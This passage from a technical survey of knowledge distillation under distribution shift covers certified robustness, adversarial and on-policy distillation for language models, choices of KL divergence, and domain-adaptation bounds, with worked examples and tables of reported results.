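One way to get a certificate is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, its output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. If the correct class has the highest score in every case that the final ranges allow, no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so most networks need special training before anyone can certify them.

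Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, add the loss from these worst-case ranges to a distillation loss on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, they certified their student's correct answers on 65.1% of test images. Their teacher was 72.4% accurate under attack, but they could not certify its answers on any of the ten images they tried. In exchange for certification, the student had lower accuracy on unattacked images, at 79.2% against the teacher's 88.7%.

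De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the same certified training with and without distillation. The distillation method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. Adding it raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%, averaged over six runs. With input changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy did not clearly improve.

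In both studies the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so neither shows how well certified robustness survives compression.

### Why a certificate doesn't cover a new scanner

A certificate with a limit of 8/255 covers only images in which every color value stays within 8 levels of the original. A scanner that brightens every pixel by 10 levels produces images outside that range, and a cartoon of a dog differs far more from any photograph of one. For speech, a similar certificate could cover faint noise added to a recording, but not a dialect's different vowels and words.

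An operator could compute a certificate for each image from the new scanner. The certificate would show that the student's answer stays the same under tiny changes to the image, but not that the answer is right. A student that mistakes every cell from that scanner for a dividing one could still give the same answer under all of those changes.

A student trained to resist attacks can also still rely on a shortcut. Changing each pixel by 8 levels can't turn a lake into a forest, so a student that recognizes waterbirds by the lake loses little accuracy under attack. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training can even increase a model's reliance on features like the lake. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes conditions in which adversarial perturbations improve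 robustness to drift.

DAD provides the opposite case. Its students did far better on renditions and sketches, yet strong attacks still reduced their accuracy to 0%.

The two kinds of robustness seem to need different targets. Goldblum and colleagues got worse results when the student copied the teacher's answer to the attacked image instead of the clean one. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse with DAD's more visible alterations. Their student scored 65.1% on renditions when it copied CLIP's answer to the altered image, and 55.6% when it copied CLIP's answer to the original. Tiny noise shouldn't change the answer, but a visible alteration may make another class somewhat more likely.

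### Averaging the student's weights

Berezovskiy and Morozov (2023), in *Weight Averaging Improves Knowledge Distillation under Domain Shift*, leave the data and the loss alone. They run ordinary distillation for 50,000 steps, discard the first 10% and average the student's weights over all the remaining steps:

final weights = (1 / 45,000) · Σ θ_t, for t from 5,001 to 50,000

The result is one network of the usual size, so it costs nothing extra to run.

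The usual explanation involves flat minima, where the loss stays low even if the weights move a little. Near a minimum, the loss for a single weight rises by roughly ½ · h · d², where d is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. If drift shifts the best weight by 0.5, the loss rises by 1.25 when the curvature is 10 but by only 0.125 when it is 1. During training, the weights tend to move around within a low-loss region, and their average should lie nearer its center, away from the steep edges. Berezovskiy and Morozov leave open whether this explains their results. The explanation also assumes that drift moves the minimum only a short distance.

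The students were tested on image styles that neither they nor the teacher had seen while training on the task. DeiT is a family of small transformers.

| Accuracy on unseen styles | Labels only | Plain distillation | With averaging | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet | 83.0% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| OfficeHome, ResNet | 61.9% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| PACS, DeiT | 85.2% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
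| OfficeHome, DeiT | 66.2% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 75.0% |

Averaging gives small but consistent gains. The averaged and plain students come from the same training runs, so only the averaging differs. More elaborate averaging methods, which use validation data to choose the steps, did no better. In every row, the remaining gap to the teacher is larger than the gain from averaging.

### Changing the loss for a noisy teacher

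REDistill addresses a different problem, a teacher that makes mistakes on the transfer data itself. Týbl and Neumann (2026), in *REDistill*, replace the KL divergence with a power divergence:

D_λ = 1 / (λ(λ + 1)) · Σ_k p_k · [ (p_k / q_k)^λ − 1 ]

Here p_k and q_k are again the teacher's and student's probabilities. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence. Týbl and Neumann set λ to 2/3, arguing from robust statistics that a larger value reduces the influence of unreliable outputs.

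REDistill's power divergence doesn't obviously make the student ignore a bad teacher. Suppose that, of two classes, the teacher gives the wrong one a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.10. The KL divergence is then 2.22 and the power divergence is 3.21, and the power divergence pulls the student's logit toward the teacher's mistake about 2.8 times as hard. For small disagreements, the two losses are almost the same. REDistill also learns from the labels, which oppose this pull, but its gains may come from something other than ignoring bad teachers.

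Those gains are modest. Across 14 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, REDistill averaged about half a point more than the same method with the KL divergence. All the tests used matched data. Even if the loss works as intended, it acts only during training, so it can't correct the teacher's errors on inputs absent from the transfer data.

### What a fair trial would hold fixed

These methods are hard to compare because their published gains use different baselines. DAD beat discrete adversarial training by 17.8 points on renditions, but only DAD had CLIP as a teacher. Its lead over plain distillation from CLIP was 13.6 points.

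Training length and pretraining can matter as much as the method. The averaging study trained its distilled students for 50,000 steps and the students that learned from labels for 5,000, so the gap between them doesn't measure distillation alone. Plain distillation from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-18 scored 85.9% on PACS in that study and 81.1% in ShiftKD. That 4.8-point difference is bigger than both the gain from averaging and the 2.5 points that ShiftKD's best augmentation added on PACS.

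Tuning can also change the result. Týbl and Neumann compared RLD, an earlier correction method, with plain distillation on one pair of networks. RLD led by 2.2 points when each method's settings were tuned for that pair, but by only 0.1 points with fixed settings. Using the same settings for both methods isn't necessarily fair either. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and their own method's settings, it reached 59.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the 64.4% that De Palma reports. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

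A fair trial would therefore give every method the same teacher, the same student with the same starting weights, and the same transfer data. It would also allow each method the same amount of computation, including time spent on attacks or new images, and the same number of settings to try, and it would choose among those settings without using labels from the drifted test set. It would repeat the comparison with several teachers, since Lee and Chung show that the best teacher depends on the student. It would test each student on matched data, on its worst known group and on an unseen domain. Without such a trial, each gain below is meaningful only relative to its own baseline.

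| Method | Drift it assumes | Information needed | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD (Zhou and colleagues) | New styles that the teacher handles well | A broadly trained teacher and an image generator | 13.6 points on renditions over plain distillation | Twice the standard training; lower matched accuracy in a small student |
| Robust distillation (Goldblum and colleagues) | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | An adversarially trained teacher | 3.5 points under attack over adversarial training alone | 8 times the training time of plain distillation |
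| CC-Dist (De Palma) | Pixel changes up to 2/255, with proof | An adversarially trained teacher | 0.9 points of certified accuracy over the same training without a teacher | About 7 points of ordinary accuracy compared with the teacher |
| Weight averaging (Berezovskiy and Morozov) | New styles | Nothing extra | 0.7 to 1.9 points on unseen styles over plain distillation | A running average of the weights |
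| REDistill (Týbl and Neumann) | None; it assumes a noisy teacher | Labels | About 0.5 points on matched data over the KL version | Negligible |
| GroupDistil (group DRO) | New proportions of known groups | A group label for every example | 3.7 points on the worst Waterbirds group over plain distillation | 8.6 points of average accuracy |

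## For language models, does training on the student's own outputs help?

Most of the drift described so far comes from outside the model, but a student language model also causes some drift itself. It learns to continue the teacher's text and then has to continue its own.

Suppose a student writes "7 × 8 = 54" on the second line of a solution. The teacher almost never makes that mistake, so the training texts contain hardly any examples of what to do next.

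Each prediction depends on the user's prompt, x, and on the prefix, the part of the answer already written. The chance of meeting a particular combination is

in training: p_train(x) · teacher(prefix | x)

in use: p_use(x) · student(prefix | x)

Prompt drift is a change in what users ask. Prefix drift is the difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, and it arises even if users ask the same questions as in the training data.

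### How errors compound

Prefix drift is an old problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert gets into, and T the number of steps. If each step costs at most 1, then

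learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

At each of T steps, the learner has a probability of about ε of leaving the expert's path, and a single departure can spoil up to T steps.

Errors really can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Imagine a student keeping track of whether a running count is odd or even. If the previous entry is right, the student gets the next one wrong with probability ε. If the previous entry is wrong, it carries the mistake forward unless a second mistake cancels it. The expected number of wrong entries is

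T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Mistakes when given the correct previous entry | Mistakes when continuing its own entries | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the number of mistakes by about 3.6. A test that always supplied the correct previous entry would show a 1% error rate at any length.

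The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats. With enough rounds, at least one version of the learner satisfies

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε + a constant

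ε is the lowest average error rate that any single learner could reach in the situations collected during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. In the counting example, an expert that recounts after the wrong entry has u = 1. An expert that continues from the wrong entry gets the rest wrong too, so u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the original. The benefit of training on the student's own text therefore depends on whether the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

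Training on the expert's behavior alone doesn't always lead to quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models normally use. If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step and could represent the expert exactly, the bound on its shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task, T. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. For experts that act partly at random, as language models usually do, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable in the worst case.

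A compressed student often can't represent its teacher exactly. For this case, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the ratio of the trained model's error to that of the best model of the same type can grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. So there is good reason to worry about prefix drift when small students write long answers, and less when the answers are short.

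### On-policy distillation and the two divergences

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student answers each training prompt, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer. Off-policy distillation uses text from a fixed source, usually the teacher. In both cases the loss is

average over prompts x and answers y of (1/L) Σ_n D(teacher, student, given x and the first n − 1 tokens of y)

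where L is the length of the answer and D measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. The methods differ only in which model writes y. On-policy training costs more, because the student has to keep writing new answers and the teacher has to score them.

Engineers also have to choose D. With p(v) as the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) as the student's, the two common choices are

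forward KL = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

reverse KL = Σ_v q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

The forward KL is the divergence in the standard distillation loss. It heavily penalizes a student that gives little probability to something the teacher often writes. The reverse KL heavily penalizes a student that often writes something the teacher finds unlikely. Suppose a solution can begin with either of two good methods or with a mistake (invented numbers):

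| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| Student B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Student A almost never uses one of the two methods but rarely makes a mistake. Student B uses both methods and makes a mistake half the time. Student B has the lower forward KL, and Student A has the lower reverse KL. A student that could match the teacher exactly would score zero on both, so the choice between them matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher.

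People usually pair off-policy text with the forward KL and on-policy text with the reverse KL, but any combination is possible. Comparing only the usual pairs therefore can't show whether the text or the divergence caused a difference in results.

### The imitation models of 2023

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported quality nearly equal to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They trained these students with the simplest form of off-policy distillation, which used only ChatGPT's text and not its probabilities.

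The results looked good at first. Crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, were much less impressive:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17% | 20% |
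| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |
| ChatGPT itself | 31% | 31% |

Training on the varied conversations made the students worse at factual questions, but training on a small set of similar questions closed nearly two thirds of the larger student's gap. The students did pick up ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. That tone probably helped wrong answers get past raters who didn't know the subject.

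Compounding errors can't explain much of this, because the answers in Natural Questions are only a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to the students' limited knowledge and the small amount of data. The models are also very weak by current standards. The study is still a useful example of prompt drift, because a broad collection of prompts did not prepare the students for a particular kind of question.

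### Teachers that share the student's base model

On-policy training can carry over to new kinds of prompt surprisingly well. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on English mathematics problems, then tested them on Chinese problems, long problems made by chaining several short ones, and code and science questions.

The results depended on whether the teacher derived from the same base model as the student (same-origin) or a different one (cross-origin). The same-origin teachers were typically copies of the student that had received further reinforcement learning. Students trained with them came close to their teacher's accuracy on English, Chinese and long problems. Training on mathematics prompts also brought these students close to the teacher on code, and training on code or science prompts brought them close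 on mathematics.

Cross-origin teachers improved the student mostly on the kind of prompt used in training. One of them, Light-R1-14B, was clearly more accurate than the same-origin Polaris-7B, but its 7-billion-parameter student was much weaker than Polaris-7B's and gained almost nothing on the long problems.

The content of the training problems hardly mattered. Problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts worked about as well as problems it had solved every time. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn how the teacher reasons rather than its answers to particular problems.

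They also tracked the overlap between the teacher's and the student's 16 most likely next tokens. The overlap started higher and rose during training with same-origin teachers, but stayed flat or fell with cross-origin teachers, even though training was minimizing the same kind of divergence. This suggests a student can get closer to a cross-origin teacher on the training prompts without becoming more like it in general.

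A student can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses. JustRL, a same-origin teacher specialized in mathematics, was worse at science than its student, and training with it lowered the student's science score even when the prompts were about mathematics. This complicates training with several specialist teachers. When Polaris-7B taught science and instruction following and Light-R1-14B taught mathematics, giving the mathematics teacher a larger share of the prompts lowered the student's mathematics scores. Chen and colleagues' robust method for three teachers adjusts the weight of each domain, and these results suggest that each adjustment may also affect the other domains.

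The findings are less encouraging for compression, because a teacher derived from the same base model as the student normally has as many parameters. The best results therefore came from passing on new skills between models of equal size. An engineer who wants a smaller model has to use a teacher with a different base model, though it may belong to the same family. In the study, such teachers were also larger than their students, so size may explain some of their poor results. Because every student trained on-policy, the study doesn't show whether off-policy training would have carried over just as well.

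### Separating the text from the loss

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They independently varied the source of the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (the size of each training step), and ran every combination three times.

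On matched questions, the best on-policy setting averaged 72% accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73%. The choice of divergence mattered much more than the source of text. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with the forward KL, for both sources of text and both learning rates, but ranged from 35% to 72% with the reverse KL.

The formulas help explain why. When the forward KL is the loss, its slope with respect to the student's logit for token v is q(v) − p(v), which always lies between −1 and 1. For the reverse KL it is

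q(v) · [ log( q(v) / p(v) ) − reverse KL ]

If the student almost never generates a token, q(v) and the slope are both close to zero, even when the teacher gives that token a high probability. The slope can be very large when the student often generates a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The reverse KL therefore depends much more on which prefixes appear in training, and it worked better on prefixes the student had generated.

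Piskorz and colleagues found that how well a model kept its earlier skills depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Results differed only modestly between on-policy and off-policy text, although other researchers had argued that on-policy training helps preserve earlier skills.

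On-policy training did help when the questions got harder. The arithmetic task, Countdown, requires combining three given numbers. On a version with four numbers, students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's, with either divergence. But after further reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, some of the off-policy students, which had started near 0%, had the best results. An engineer who plans such training can't assume that on-policy students will keep their early lead.

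The teachers' answers in these experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. In a further test on mathematics problems, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens, on-policy text with the reverse KL gave the best result. This fits the theory, but the test had only one run per setting.

Two other studies also found more benefit from on-policy text. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Training these models on their own text instead of the teacher's, with the same prompts, consistently improved performance at 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a large effect. According to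 its proof, a student of this type can match its teacher perfectly in every situation that off-policy training covers and still generate the wrong text almost every time, even when it fills in the text in only two steps.

The other study, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026), tested different mixtures of teacher-written and student-written text, all with the forward KL. As the setting that controls the student's share rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 1.0, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to 65.3% and then 67.2%. The answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

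### Keeping the teacher's uncertainty

Jin and colleagues were mainly concerned with a side effect of the reverse KL. Like Student A, a model trained with it tends to settle on one way of continuing where the teacher would consider several. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

In mathematical answers, the teacher's entropy was at least 1.0 at 18.5% of tokens, compared with 6.8% for a student after ordinary on-policy distillation.

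Their method always uses the reverse KL and adds the forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8:

loss at each token = reverse KL + (forward KL if H > 0.8, otherwise 0)

In the earlier example, the teacher's entropy is 0.88, so the distillation method would add the forward KL. Student A's loss would rise from 0.55 to 1.56, mostly because the student gives the second method too little probability. The loss does not change at tokens where the teacher is nearly certain.

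The gains over ordinary on-policy distillation are largest when the student gets several attempts. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the chance that at least one of eight answers was right rose by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and by 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.8 points, respectively.

Jin and colleagues also tested a student with 1.7 billion parameters on other subjects, although it had trained only on mathematics:

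| | Off-policy | On-policy | Entropy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 27.0% | 30.1% | 31.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 37.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions, adjusted for length) | 19.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |

The on-policy student did better on all three tests. However, it was trained with the reverse KL and the off-policy student with the forward KL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training, which is the problem Piskorz and colleagues set out to avoid. The entropy-aware method gained about 1 point more than on-policy training on each test, but that gain doesn't show how a student would perform on prompts that are also unfamiliar to the teacher.

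### When the teacher can't finish the student's answer

DAgger helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and a teacher sometimes can't. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, found such a case with models that read both images and text. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 2-billion-parameter student on chart questions and geometry problems. Their off-policy students learned only from correct teacher answers.

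On charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its answers, on-policy and off-policy training gave similar results. On-policy training reached 82.6% with 300 questions, and off-policy training reached 84.0% with 3,000.

On geometry problems, the teacher finished only 78% of its answers within the length limit. With 900 training problems, the off-policy students scored 48.1% and the on-policy students, which trained on their own outputs, scored 40.2%. Most of this gap came from unfinished answers, since the on-policy students finished 63% of the problems and the off-policy students 76%. Allowing longer answers widened the score gap to almost 11 points. When the researchers continued training the off-policy students on-policy, their share of finished answers fell from 76% to 62%.

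Yang and colleagues then had the teacher take over the on-policy students' answers after 256 tokens, with room for 512 more. The teacher finished about 80% of the answers the students had finished but only 16% of those they had not. In answers that ran out of space, the teacher never assigned stopping a probability above 0.001, so its feedback contained almost no signal to stop. The unfinished answers came from different and perhaps harder problems, so this doesn't prove that the teacher caused the failure.

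Off-policy training also benefited from a filter. Without it, the off-policy students fell to 44.5%, still about 4 points above the on-policy students. Keeping every finished answer, right or wrong, gave 47.3%. Distil-Whisper's developers likewise discarded the teacher's worst transcripts before training. On-policy training has no equally simple filter, because the teacher's faults appear in its scores for the student's text. Yang and colleagues tried training on only the student's finished answers, but this didn't help.

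Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, offer a mathematical reason why on-policy training can be both helpful and fragile. They treat the student's starting version as a second teacher that keeps it from changing too much. With two equally weighted teachers, the best student under each divergence gives an answer the probability

forward KL: (p₁ + p₂) / 2

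reverse KL: √(p₁ · p₂), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one

Suppose there are two possible answers and the student initially gives the right one a probability of 0.98. If the new teacher gives each answer 0.5, the forward KL lowers the student's probability to 0.74 and the reverse KL lowers it to about 0.88, so the reverse KL preserves more of what the student had learned. But if the new teacher gives the right answer only 0.0001, the forward KL lowers the student's probability to 0.49 and the reverse KL lowers it to about 0.07, so one badly wrong teacher can nearly eliminate a correct answer under the reverse KL.

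The experiments suggest that neither effect matters most in practice. In Piskorz and colleagues' study, retention depended far more on the learning rate. In the geometry experiment, the share of finished answers stayed at 60% after the switch to the forward KL. The teacher's poor feedback on unfinished answers seems a more likely cause than the choice of divergence.

### Prompts and prefixes need different remedies

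The chart study also shows how little on-policy training may do for prompt drift. Yang and colleagues took the students trained on ChartQA and tested them on two other collections of charts:

| | ChartQA (matched) | CharXiv | ChartQAPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 66.8% | 25.8% | 27.6% |
| Off-policy, 3,000 questions | 84.0% | 28.9% | 32.6% |
| On-policy, 3,000 questions | 82.5% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
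| Teacher | 84.4% | 41.2% | 40.6% |

Off-policy training closed 98% of the gap between student and teacher on the matched test, but only 20% on CharXiv and 38% on ChartQAPro. On-policy training did no better. Across both collections and four amounts of training data, only one of the eight differences between the methods was clearly more than chance, a 3-point lead for on-policy training on CharXiv with 100 questions.

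We should expect this if the two kinds of drift are separate problems. On-policy training changes the prefixes the student learns from, but the prompts still come from the training collection. A student trained on ChartQA learns to continue its own answers about ChartQA charts, which helps on CharXiv charts only to the extent that the skill transfers.

How well the benefit carries over seems to depend on the models and the tasks. Li and colleagues saw the widest transfer when the teacher was a slightly altered version of the student, and the student probably already had most of the necessary skills. The four-number puzzles required the same skill as the three-number ones but gave the student more chances to make mistakes, so practice in continuing its own attempts could help directly. A small student may lack the ability to read unfamiliar scientific charts, and practice on its own ChartQA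 answers can't supply that ability.

An engineer can check which problem a student has by measuring its divergence from the teacher in four conditions (invented numbers):

| | Teacher's prefixes | Student's prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| New prompts | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Prefix drift alone raises the divergence from 0.05 to 0.25, and on-policy training directly targets this rise. Prompt drift alone raises it from 0.05 to 0.15. If prompt drift had the larger effect, money would be better spent on collecting new prompts than on on-policy training with the old ones. Lower divergence from the teacher doesn't reliably make a better student, and in the geometry study the teacher's own behavior was part of the problem.

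On-policy training on real users' prompts addresses both kinds of drift at once. It needs no human labels, and neither does updating a draft model in speculative decoding. Before starting, the engineer should check whether the teacher can take over a sample of the student's failed answers and correct them. If it can't, filtered answers written by the teacher are probably better training data.

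## What a robust method could guarantee, and under which assumptions

No distillation method can guarantee good results under every drift. Suppose two students for a yes-or-no task both match the teacher on every kind of input in the transfer data but give opposite answers on every other kind. If the inputs in use are all of other kinds and student A gets 10% of them wrong, student B gets 90% wrong. Both students have the same distillation loss and benchmark score, so a guarantee based only on those results must hold for both. Because their answers are opposite, at least one student gets half or more of these inputs wrong, so the guaranteed error rate can't be lower than the 50% expected from guessing.

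Real students aren't this extreme, because training favors some solutions over others. But *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) includes a proof that no learning method can avoid the problem. If the features learned in one domain are useful in another, there are infinitely many other domains in which using them is worse than ignoring the input. Most inputs in those domains lie outside the original data, and the original data don't constrain their labels.

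Researchers often assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct label. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that this assumption isn't enough to guarantee low error on the new inputs, even if the learner has unlabeled examples of them. The old and new inputs must also be similar, and some classifier of the chosen type must do well on both. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), if either condition fails, a learner's error can exceed 50% more than half the time.

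These proofs apply to learners with no labels for the new inputs. A teacher can label any input, so distillation offers a way around them, but only where the teacher's labels are correct.

### The coverage bound

The student's error is at most the teacher's error plus their rate of disagreement, so a guarantee has to limit both. The coverage bound limits disagreement. Let p(x) be the share of the transfer data that consists of input x, and q(x) its share of the inputs in use. Let d(x) be 1 if the student and teacher disagree on x and 0 if they agree. Then

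disagreement in use = Σ q(x) · d(x) = Σ [q(x) / p(x)] · p(x) · d(x) ≤ C · (matched disagreement)

where C is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). If no input becomes more than C times as common, disagreement can't grow by more than a factor of C.

Suppose a voice assistant sorts spoken commands. Phone-line recordings make up 1% of its transfer data but 30% of its traffic. The student disagrees with its teacher on every phone recording and on 1.01% of the others:

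matched disagreement = 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 1.01% = 2%

disagreement in use = 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 1.01% = 30.7%

The 2% disagreement on the benchmark includes a complete failure on phone calls. Phone recordings became 30 times as common, so the bound on disagreement after the shift is 30 × 2% = 60%. Disagreement would reach 60% only if all of the benchmark disagreement were on inputs that became 30 times as common, and here only half of it is.

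The bound is demanding when C is large. To promise at most 5% disagreement in use with C = 30, an engineer has to show that matched disagreement is at most 0.17%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 test inputs, even if the two models never disagreed on any of them. Testing phone recordings separately takes far fewer inputs. If the models agree on 59 in a row, their disagreement on phone recordings is below 5% with the same confidence. In this example, the problem would have shown up on the first recording.

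For an input that never occurs in the transfer data, p(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the bound is empty. If such inputs make up a share s of the traffic, the most anyone can say is

disagreement in use ≤ s + C · (matched disagreement)

with C now taken over the remaining inputs. This counts every new kind of input as a disagreement, which may seem too pessimistic. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, found that it can be close to the truth. They distilled a version of CLIP on pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, then tested the student on all four combinations. The teacher was 93.8% accurate on its worst group and the student 13.0%. For one student, 94% of the disagreements fell on the two combinations missing from training.

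### What unlabeled inputs add

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that adds a term for drift instead of multiplying. Consider all the classifiers of some type, and suppose both the student and the teacher are among them. For each pair, compare how often the two disagree on the transfer data and how often they disagree in use. Let D be the largest difference for any pair. Then

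disagreement in use ≤ matched disagreement + D

An engineer can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell transfer inputs from deployment inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger D is. In the voice example, D is at most 0.29, because the share of phone recordings rose by 29 percentage points and nothing else changed. The limit is then 2% + 29% = 31%, about half the coverage bound. If matched disagreement were only 0.1%, the coverage bound would be tighter, at 3% compared with 29.1%.

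An engineer who already has unlabeled inputs from deployment can run both models on them and count the disagreements. D has the advantage of applying to every student of the chosen type, including those not yet trained.

Unlabeled inputs can't be used to detect the teacher's mistakes. To bound a classifier's error instead of its disagreement with another model, Ben-David and colleagues must add a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type could have across the two domains. Suppose a bank changes its definition of fraud while its customers' payments stay the same. D is then zero and the student still agrees with its teacher, but both are wrong about every payment the change affects, and the bank would need new labels to find this out.

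Unlabeled data can still save a lot of labeling. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, nearly all of these examples can be unlabeled inputs from the new domain, which distillation can use directly.

### Which drifts to cover

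An engineer has to specify the set of distributions a guarantee covers. The obvious choice is mixtures of known groups, which group DRO uses. The engineer sets the size of this set by listing the groups and, if possible, limiting each group's share of the mixture. Listing more groups protects more people but leaves fewer test examples in each group.

A divergence ball needs no groups. It contains every distribution q for which

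Σ p(x) · f( q(x) / p(x) ) ≤ ρ

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and ρ is the radius. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists both as prominent examples.

The radius is hard to interpret. The drift toward phone recordings has a χ² divergence of 0.29²/0.01 + 0.29²/0.99 = 8.5. If phone recordings had started at 50% and risen by the same 29 points, the divergence would be only 0.34.

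*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes a related set that is easier to interpret, containing every distribution in which no input becomes more than 1/α times as common. Guarding against this set is the same as protecting every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, without anyone having to name them. The worst expected loss in the set is the average of the highest share α of losses, so with 3,000 test inputs and α = 1/30, an engineer would average the 100 highest losses. The coverage bound with C = 30 applies to exactly this set. The drifted traffic in the voice example is one of these subpopulations, made up of all the phone recordings (1% of the data) and enough other inputs to bring the total to 3.3%.

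The same drift belongs to many different sets, and the choice among them changes the guarantee. With matched disagreement of 2%, these are the limits:

| Set of drifts | Most disagreement possible |
|---|---|
| Phone recordings rise to at most 30% of traffic | 31% |
| χ² divergence of at most 8.5 | 43% |
| No input becomes more than 30 times as common | 60% |
| Any mixture of phone and other recordings | 100% |

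The χ² figure comes from δ + √(ρ · δ · (1 − δ)), where δ is the matched disagreement. An engineer who knows more about the likely drift can give a stronger guarantee.

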